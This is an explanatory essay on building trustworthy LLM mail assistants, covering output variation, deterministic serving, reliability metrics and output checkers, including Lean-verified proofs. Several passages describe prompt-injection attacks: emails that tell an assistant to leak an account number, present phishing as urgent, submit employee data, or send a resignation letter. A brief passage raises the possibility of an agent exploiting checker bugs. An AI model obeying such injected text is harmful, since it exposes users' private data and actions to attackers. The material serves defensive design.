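# Designing trustworthy LLM assistants when outputs vary and inputs may be hostile

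## What the designer has to assume about the model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and produces an answer by choosing one piece after another. An assistant is the whole system a user relies on, made up of the model, its tools, its data and the ordinary software around it. Early chat assistants only answered questions. Many current ones also read their user's mail, open web pages and send messages, so a mistake can now reveal private information as well as produce a bad answer.

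Calling an LLM assistant trustworthy means making a claim that someone else can check. The claim may be that the assistant never does a certain thing, or that it does so very rarely. The methods for supporting such claims come from computer security, software verification and statistics. They all have to assume that the same request may produce different outputs on different runs, and that an attacker may have written some of the text the model reads.

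### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the text so far, its context, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. A routine called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the context, and then the model repeats the computation for the next token.

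*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, includes a toy example with four candidate tokens. If we keep three and relabel them for a mail assistant, the candidates are "reply", "ask" and "archive", with scores of 2.5, 1.35 and 1.0.

| Temperature | reply | ask | archive | Chance that two runs pick the same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.77 |
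| 1.0 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 0.491 | 0.277 | 0.232 | 0.37 |

A greedy decoder takes the most likely token, so it picks "reply" every time. A sampling decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.649 gives "reply", one between 0.649 and 0.855 gives "ask", and anything higher gives "archive". Although "reply" is by far the most likely token, two sampled runs choose the same token slightly less than half the time.

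Each chosen token enters the context for the next, so an early difference affects everything after it. The number of possible continuations also grows very fast. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so nobody can vet an assistant by reading everything it might write.

### From text to action

A model by itself only emits text. It acts through tool calls, which are requests that ordinary software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the exchange as a loop. The developer's program sends the model the user's message with a list of tools and the form of each tool's arguments. If the model responds with a structured request, such as a call to the mail tool with a recipient and a body, the program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and returns the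 result to the model as text. The loop repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool.

Software can still refuse a model's request before acting on it, and a good deal of assistant design depends on that check. If the software carries out whatever it receives, one sampled token can decide whether the assistant sends a message or files it.

One example, adapted from two small agents that Dongol (2026) uses to test definitions of security in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, is an assistant that can read its user's email and calendar, send mail and fetch web pages, and that holds the user's account number in memory. One of its two tasks is to summarise the inbox, which requires reading mail and showing text to the user, so nothing has to leave the machine. The other is to answer a meeting request, for which it must tell an outsider when the user is free. That is private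 information, so a flat ban on sending private data would make the task impossible.

Suppose an email in the inbox contains an instruction for the assistant to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number added to the URL. If the model emits that call and the software runs it, the attacker can read the number in the request. The user sees a summary and may not notice anything wrong.

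### The same request, different outputs

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls LLMs "nondeterministic by design" and contrasts them with compilers. A compiler translates a program without changing what it does, and any change in behavior counts as a bug. An LLM told to add error handling may catch exceptions on one run and add logging on another.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt, greedy decoding and a fixed numerical environment gives the same output each time. But a designer who rents the model over the internet seldom controls all of these. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out temperature and the two related sampling settings. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offers a seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence,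 but promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response. Small numerical differences on the server can also shift the probabilities, and a live inbox changes between runs. The safe assumption is therefore that outputs will vary, unless someone has shown otherwise for the particular deployment.

### Text that an attacker wrote

Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions placed in its input as if a legitimate party had given them. In direct injection, the instructions arrive in the user's own turn. In indirect injection, they arrive in content the assistant reads while working. Indirect injection is the greater worry for an assistant with tools, because the victim is a user who has done nothing wrong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer's instructions and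 the user's direct input as trusted and everything else as untrusted, including email, web pages, files, tool results and the assistant's own stored memory. Even the user's calendar contains text from outsiders, who write the invitations in it. The paper adds that the user's input can be wrongly trusted too, because someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text.

Attackers have hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. Each message carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and a concealed instruction that could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Common hiding places include HTML comments, invisible text and zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread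 the campaign was, so the report doesn't show how common such attacks are.

Hostile instructions don't have to be hidden. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had reported as an attack on ChatGPT. The email read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but further down it included a claim that the assistant had full authorization to retrieve and process employee profiles, and an instruction to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, with one particular request from the user, the attack worked 50% of the time. The example shows both hostile input and varying output, since the same text sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

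### Why the model cannot simply ignore it

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which text to obey and which only to read. Security engineers solved a similar-looking problem decades ago. To look up a customer, a website might take the name a visitor typed and paste it into a database query written in SQL. A visitor who typed a quotation mark followed by some SQL could end the name early and make the database run the rest as a command. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterized queries fixed it. The programmer sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database settles the query's structure before inserting the name, so nothing the visitor typed can become a command.

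The fix for SQL injection works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. Narisetty and colleagues observe that natural language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". If a developer puts markers around an email to label it as data, the markers become more text in the context. They may make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but nothing forces it to treat the email as data.

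Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this observation into a theorem. The property they want is that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory should depend on what untrusted text means and never on how somebody encoded it. Rewriting the same email in another encoding, for instance, should leave the decision to send mail unchanged. They prove that no mechanism working only inside the shared computation can guarantee this. One step concerns a detector that inspects the model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error any such detector can reach is

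error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best detector is still wrong once in a hundred cases.

How much the theorem establishes depends on the overlap. The vectors that enter the model certainly overlap, since the word "send" gets the same vector whoever typed it. Deeper in the network, where the model has mixed in position and surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't give the size of the error in any actual model, which might be tiny, or show how often attacks work.

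Training may well reduce that frequency. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes one attempt, in which developers wrap instructions and data in typed, numbered blocks and train the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. This training encourages the model to keep instructions and data separate but doesn't enforce the separation. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems whose design guarantees separation, including any in which a policy engine outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

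### Random failure and chosen failure

Designers can't treat injection as one more source of error to measure and reduce, because an attacker chooses the input. Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant fails on input x, taken over the randomness of its runs. Reliability on ordinary mail depends on the average of f(x) over the messages that actually arrive, but an attacker will use the input with the highest f(x) they can find. If the assistant fails on only one possible message in a million, but always fails on that one, its average is excellent, yet an attacker who has found the message will succeed every time.

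Averaging over runs can make an attack more likely to succeed. Suppose the assistant decides by majority vote over three independent runs. If each run errs on an ordinary message with probability 0.1, the vote errs with probability 0.028. For an email like OpenAI's, with a success rate of 0.5, the vote leaves the rate unchanged. If an attacker has tuned an email until its success rate is 0.9, the vote raises that rate to 0.972.

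Removing the randomness does not solve the problem either. If an assistant is fully repeatable, an attack that works once works every time on the same input, and the attacker can rehearse it on a copy. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes roughly this kind of rehearsal, which the company ran against its own browser agent. A second model wrote an injection, tested it against a simulation of the agent, read the resulting trace and revised the text, repeating this several times. Unlike outside attackers, it also saw the agent's private reasoning. One email it found told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

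*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports evidence on the other side. Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a file of secrets. It received more than 6,000 emails, some of them sophisticated, and never leaked the secrets. This result deserves some weight for attacks of the kind those people sent, but it is harder to tell what it implies for a quiet attack on an ordinary inbox. The assistant had instructions not to reply to anyone, and around the 500th email it noted in its memory that the volume looked like a coordinated security exercise. When the first few emails in a batch were obvious attacks, it also treated the rest with more suspicion, until Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately.

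### Two kinds of guarantee

A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often something fails, valid for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For example, a designer might be able to guarantee that the summary omits an urgent message in at most 2% of cases, if the test messages resemble the user's mail. An attacker can break that condition by writing an email unlike the test messages. A worst-case guarantee holds for every output the model could give, within stated assumptions, so it holds however the attacker devised the email.

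The inbox summary shows how a designer can get a worst-case guarantee from an unreliable model. Before any email reaches the model, the surrounding software withdraws the tools for fetching pages and sending mail. The model may still request the attacker's page, but the software blocks the request. While the tools stay withdrawn, nothing the model outputs can send the account number out through them. The designer's assumptions are about ordinary software: every tool call passes through the check, the check has no bug, and the screen showing the summary loads nothing from the web. Dongol proves results of this form for every model behaviour within a precisely stated class, and notes that benchmarks "cannot show that no attack succeeds".

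The same restriction would stop the assistant from answering the meeting request, because that requires sending mail after reading mail. A checker that refuses every call is perfectly secure in this sense but useless, so Dongol says task completion needs a separate check. Even where a proof covers what the assistant can leak, how well it does its job usually still has to be measured statistically.

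The same model, equally vulnerable to injected instructions in both assistants, leaks the account number in one but cannot leak it through those tools in the other. Trustworthiness is therefore a property of the assistant, and a vendor's figures for the model alone are not enough to establish it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also treats vulnerabilities as products of the whole application, including its data, tools and human users. For tools, Narisetty and colleagues conclude that an agent's harmful action is a failure of authorization, and that software outside the model can decide what to authorize.

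Some attacks can cause harm even when the assistant isn't authorized to act, though. The phishing emails that Barracuda analysed were designed to manipulate the assistant's summary. An assistant with no outgoing tools could still tell its user that a fraudulent message is urgent, and the user could then open the attachment.

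## Measuring how much outputs vary and deciding how much repeatability to buy

A designer can switch off some of the variation between runs, known as non-determinism, without a tradeoff. Removing the variation that comes from the server's arithmetic slows the system, and some variation comes from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation by the layer where it enters, and four of the sources they list matter most for the mail assistant.

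| Source | Example in the mail assistant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The decoder draws "ask" where it drew "reply" before | Greedy decoding, or a recorded seed |
| Server arithmetic | The same inbox gives slightly different token probabilities | Control over how the server computes; a seed does not help |
| Context and tool results | A new email arrives, or a web page changes | Save the exact context and tool results, then replay them |
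| Model updates | The provider changes the model behind the same name | Record the version and retest after a change |

A designer can tell these sources of variation apart by removing them one at a time. The designer first saves everything the model received in one run, including the tool results, and feeds it back in. If the outputs still differ, the designer turns sampling off. Any remaining variation comes from the server, unless the provider has changed the model in the meantime, which can happen without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud providers may serve a new version under an old name, and that OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" field to help developers notice such changes.

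### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so services that accept this setting usually treat it as an instruction to decode greedily. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical scores would produce identical text. In practice, however, rounding makes the scores differ slightly from run to run.

Many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format with so few digits that the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. Because results are rounded to fit the format, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are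 added first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

A model computes its scores from many sums, most of them long. The order of addition depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out an operation on the graphics processor (GPU). To use the GPU efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, the kernel can give each GPU core its own sums. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

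The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The user of the mail assistant can't see or control this, so to them the result seems to vary for no reason.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes varying outputs to changes in the batch, rather than to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation. The company, an AI developer, repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time. But when it multiplied the first row of a matrix alone, and then as part of the full matrix, the results for that row differed. Each computation is repeatable as long as the batch stays the same. The company adds that servers running on ordinary processors have the same problem.

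Most of these differences are too small to matter, but they change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. A greedy decoder picks "know" on the first run and "have" on the second, and the texts diverge from there.

The softmax formula shows which choices are most sensitive to small changes in token scores. When only two tokens are plausible, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. That is about 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only 0.01δ when p is 0.99. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside different prompts, on four models and four kinds of processor. Probabilities near 0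 or 1 hardly changed, while those between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably. Model size made little difference, at least between 270 million and 12 billion parameters.

This also explains why a fixed seed is not enough when sampling is on. In the earlier example, a draw below 0.649 made the assistant choose "reply". If rounding moves that boundary to 0.645 on the next run, a seed that produces a draw of 0.647 gives "reply" the first time and "ask" the second.

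It is less clear whether large or small batches produce more variation. Fu and colleagues saw more variation as they raised the batch size from 2 to 16 on a single GPU. Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller batches, comparing sizes from 8 to 32 on two or four GPUs. The set-ups differ enough that both findings may be right, but designers shouldn't assume that outputs will vary less when a server has little traffic.

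### Removing the effect of other users

Batch invariance means that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved it by rewriting the three kinds of kernel that add up long lists of numbers, so that each always adds in the same order. Their matrix multiplication kernel uses one configuration for every batch size and ran about 20% slower than the standard library. Their kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, splits the context into pieces of a fixed size. A context of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

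To test the kernels, the company asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. A standard server produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical throughout.

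Only the kernels changed, so this is good evidence about the cause. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary requests diverge, because it covers one prompt on one model. The first divergence was harmless, since Queens is in New York City, so counting distinct texts can make an assistant look much less consistent than it is.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much answers change when greedy decoding is run under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one small reasoning model on the MATH500 mathematics problems, the outputs for more than 90% of the examples diverged at some point, yet the standard deviation of the accuracy was only about 1 percentage point. On AIME'24, a harder set, it was about 9 points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, but variation of about 9 points could still reverse a comparison between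 two models. Changes can also cancel out in the total, so individual users may get different answers even when overall accuracy is stable.

### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed its method on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, with 1,000 requests. The standard server took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. Other developers have since tried to reduce the slowdown.

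SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a deterministic mode built on the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs per test and the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode also works with sampling on, deriving the random noise from a seed the developer supplies with each request, so the same input and seed always give the same sample. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

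This approach slows even the requests that don't need repeatable answers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran eleven requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in the normal mode. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

LLM-42 leaves the fast kernels in place and corrects their output afterwards. The server generates a run of tokens, then a verifier, which is the same model, recomputes them in a window of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order when their inputs have the same shape, so the verifier's result is repeatable even though the first pass wasn't. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the verifier's token, discards the rest of the window and resumes from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored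 during the fast pass, since their rounding differences could affect later tokens.

The system recomputed about 7% of its tokens with 32-token windows and about 46% with 256-token windows, but small windows make poor use of the GPU. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests at once. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and only requests marked as deterministic go through the check. Two limits of the prototype would matter for an assistant. Each check briefly pauses every other request, and the server can't reuse stored work on text that several requests share, such as the instructions and tool list that the mail assistant sends at every step.

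The later systems *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) also rely on fixed batch shapes. *CoRun* pads each batch to one of a few repeatable shapes, so that ordinary kernels give a request the same result whatever other requests are in the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, instead describes batch-invariant kernels written for that model from end to end.

| Method | Reported cost against the ordinary mode |
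|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS | 34% more time on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, Gond and colleagues | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42 with one request in eleven deterministic, Gond and colleagues | 2% fewer tokens per second |
| The batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source server, *BlockLock* | More than double the latency |
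| Fixed batch shape, *BlockLock* | 5% to 7% more latency |
| Batch-invariant decoding, *DeepSeek-V4* | "Negligible" |

These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different models, hardware and workloads. They do suggest that the overhead of determinism depends more on engineering effort than on any inherent minimum.

A buyer should also check what a deterministic mode covers. *Vosti* (2026) proposes a strict definition: for a fixed model, configuration, prompt and sampler state, every run must produce exactly the same scores at every position. Its tests varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and whether it reused earlier work. Both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode gave mismatched scores. Scores can differ without changing any token, so this doesn't contradict the LMSYS results, but it means a mode can pass one set of tests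 without being deterministic in general.

Higher precision is another option. When Yuan and colleagues switched from BF16 to FP32, a 32-bit format, the share of MATH500 examples that diverged fell from over 90% to 2.2%. FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Neither method guarantees identical outputs, since rounding errors remain. But higher precision also helps when the hardware changes, whereas Thinking Machines Lab says its method may not give the same outputs after a change of GPU or software version.

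All of these methods need control of the server. A designer who rents a model can only buy the repeatability that the provider sells.

### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

Whatever the designer buys, the inbox will still change, and most assistants will still sample. The practical question is then how often the assistant does the job properly when asked again and again. Two measures with confusingly similar names give very different answers. If a task succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

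pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  (at least one of k runs succeeds)

pass^k = pᵏ  (all k runs succeed)

An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time. To succeed in all eight 99% of the time, it would need a per-run success rate of about 99.87%.

Pass@k suits work where someone can inspect several attempts and keep the best one, as when a programmer runs tests on several drafts. The mail assistant usually gets one attempt, and nobody can unsend an email, so pass^k is closer to what its user experiences. Pass@k does fit an attacker who can keep trying, because the attacker needs only one success. An injection that works on 10% of runs has a 57% chance of working at least once in eight attempts.

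Estimating these quantities takes some care. Suppose the designer runs a task N times and sees c successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, which averages over every way of choosing k of the N runs. The same reasoning for pass^k gives

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate for eight in a row is 35%. Simply raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, and on average that shortcut is too optimistic.

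It is also a mistake to average over tasks first and then raise the average to a power. Suppose the assistant summarises the inbox correctly every time but answers meeting requests correctly 80% of the time. Its average is 90%, which raised to the eighth power gives a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. The actual chance is 100% for one task and 17% for the other, which averages 58%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that runs of the same task are often not independent. For example, if a calendar server is down for an hour, every run in that hour may fail.

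*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, but its score for succeeding all 20 times was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest all-20 score, 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, with 58.31%, but second on succeeding all 20 times, with 46.89%. If every task had been equally hard for it, a 58% average would have made 20 successes in a row almost impossible, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it nearly always gets right. The paper used a plug-in estimate, like the shortcut above, so the all-20 scores are probably slightly too high.

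*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. A task the assistant never solves needs a better model or a different design, or should be left out of the product. A task it solves only sometimes is more dangerous, because it may well work in a demonstration. After a single test run, a designer can't tell it apart from a task the assistant always solves, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that published results too often rest on one run.

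The designer also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome, of trajectory (the sequence of actions an agent takes) and of cost. Two runs might send the same correct reply to a meeting request even though one read the whole mailbox first, a difference in trajectory that matters to anyone worried about private data. Two differently worded versions of the inbox summary, however, are equally good if both mention the urgent message.

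### Whether trust requires determinism

It is hard to defend the claim that deterministic inference is sufficient for trustworthy AI, although the boldest position in this debate holds that it is both necessary and sufficient. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of practitioners, found that they converge on a three-part definition: a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing it should not. Determinism provides only the consistency, so a deterministic assistant could still leak an account number every time a certain email arrives.

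Determinism isn't always necessary either. Removing the mail and web tools before the model reads the inbox prevents the account number from leaking through them, even if the model's outputs vary. One practitioner in the study reported not trusting AI at all and relying on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates, which can also work when outputs vary.

If something goes wrong, a log of the context, outputs and tool calls shows what the assistant did without anyone having to rerun the model, but readers have to trust whoever keeps the log. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for customers who don't trust the operator to have run the model it claims. The operator publishes each result in encrypted form, and during a challenge period others can repeat the computation on the same type of GPU. Correct runs match bit for bit, so any difference is evidence of a fault or fraud. Without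 exact repeatability, a challenger would have to argue about whether a difference was just rounding.

Joshi and colleagues argue the opposite, that "deterministic inference kills". They report that testing a model on one fixed answer per prompt hides rare but dangerous outputs, which appear only when the tester draws many samples and varies the wording. Deterministic inference also rules out methods that sample several lines of reasoning and compare them, such as by voting. They want a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning rather than identical text.

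Joshi and colleagues are right about testing, but much of their argument is against greedy decoding and single samples, and it applies less to repeatable arithmetic. SGLang's seeded sampling gives testers both variation and repeatability, because they can draw 1,000 different answers from 1,000 seeds and then replay any bad one exactly.

An attack that works once on a fully repeatable assistant works every time. Using a fresh, secret seed for each request partly avoids this, and logging the seed still allows replay. This is a weak defence on its own, because a malicious email that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

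For the mail assistant, the cheapest useful measure is to keep a complete log and save tool results so that a test can run again on the same inbox. If the designer runs the model on their own servers, deterministic serving is worth paying for in regression tests, where a changed output should indicate a changed program, and for replaying incidents. Paying for it on every live request makes sense mainly when an outsider must be able to rerun the computation. Otherwise, the money is probably better spent on repeated test runs, which can find tasks the assistant completes only some of the time.

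## Checking outputs before anyone relies on them

Repeated test runs show how often an assistant fails, but they don't stop a particular bad answer from reaching the user. To catch such answers, the designer can put a checker between the model and the user. A checker is deterministic software that tests each of the model's outputs against a written rule, and the assistant uses only the outputs that pass.

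If a checker tests each draft against a rule and has no bugs, every accepted output is guaranteed to obey that rule, even in the worst case. Variation between runs then affects only how long the assistant takes to produce an acceptable output. If each draft passes independently with probability p, the assistant needs 1/p drafts on average.

Errors that the checker misses matter more when the assistant keeps drafting until an answer passes. Suppose 60% of drafts are right and pass the check, 38% are wrong and fail it, and 2% are wrong but pass. The user then gets a wrong answer 2 times in 62, or about 3.2% of the time. This is far lower than the 40% error rate without a check, but a checker's value depends on which wrong answers it lets through.

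### Format, values, tests and records

The weakest useful check is whether the output has the right form. For a meeting reply, the designer might require a structured record with a recipient, a start time and an end time. Software can test the record once the model has finished, or it can enforce the form while the model is writing, which is called constrained decoding. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the form allows next and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those other tokens a probability of zero, so the model can't produce a malformed record unless it reaches its length limit before finishing.

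A well-formed record can still contain the wrong date. A strict form can even hide missing information. If it has no way to show that the email gave no time, the model has to make one up. The form should therefore include an explicit "not stated" option.

Checks on values catch more errors. The software can confirm that the meeting starts in the future and ends after it starts, that the slot is free on the calendar, and that the recipient is the person who sent the request.

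Tests provide a stronger check for code and other outputs that a computer can run. Trail of Bits describes a developer who asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied code. Claude's change stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. A check for crashes alone would have missed this. The project's existing tests caught it, though tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

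The natural way to check a summary or report is to compare it with the source records. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write damage reports on medical devices. Before the model writes anything, logical rules confirm that the necessary inputs are present. Afterwards, the software extracts dates, numbers and identifiers from the report and the source material and compares them exactly. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags an identifier that differs. Sentences cannot be compared exactly, so the system combines five measures of how similar each statement is to the source.

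The researchers planted errors and omissions and ran each component 100 times.

| What the check covers | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

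Even the exact comparison, which is deterministic, missed 17% of the invented values. Comparing two dates is trivial once the software has found them, so it probably missed values that its patterns failed to find, such as a slightly corrupted identifier in the middle of a sentence. Invented statements are harder to catch because a plausible one may be worded almost like a true one.

In a timed trial, one expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. Total working time was 30% lower with HAIMEDA, although the final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person are weak evidence that the tool saves time, but the longer review suggests that a checker of this kind may not replace careful reading.

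### Proofs that software can check

In a formal proof, every step follows from fixed rules of logic, so software can check the whole proof. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them. People used to write these proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's models produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

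The clearest case of an unreliable proposer with a reliable checker is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026. Alpöge had written it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

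- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

Nobody had to read 17 million lines to reach this verdict. According to pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, two of its 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the others supply the argument. The check would have been just as strong however Claude had written that argument, and however many attempts had failed first. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a log of the checks, records that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes and that the main theorems use only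 Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because Lean lets an author assume a missing part of a proof, and a list of the axioms exposes any such gap.

The checker also has to be correct. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of the checker nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug.

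Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile and knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that had passed the kernel. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in nanoda. Paulson's objection to simply adding more checkers is fair, but a better remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. Bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche could still defeat it, so a second version, con-ron, uses a different programming language and compiler. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

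In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), the creator of con-leche, reports no case so far of an AI agent exploiting a bug in Lean without being asked to. The precaution is still sensible, because a model that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof.

### The statement and the intention

A specification is the precise statement to be proved or checked, and it may differ from what the user wants. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone writes "natural numbers" in Lean instead, the statement compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

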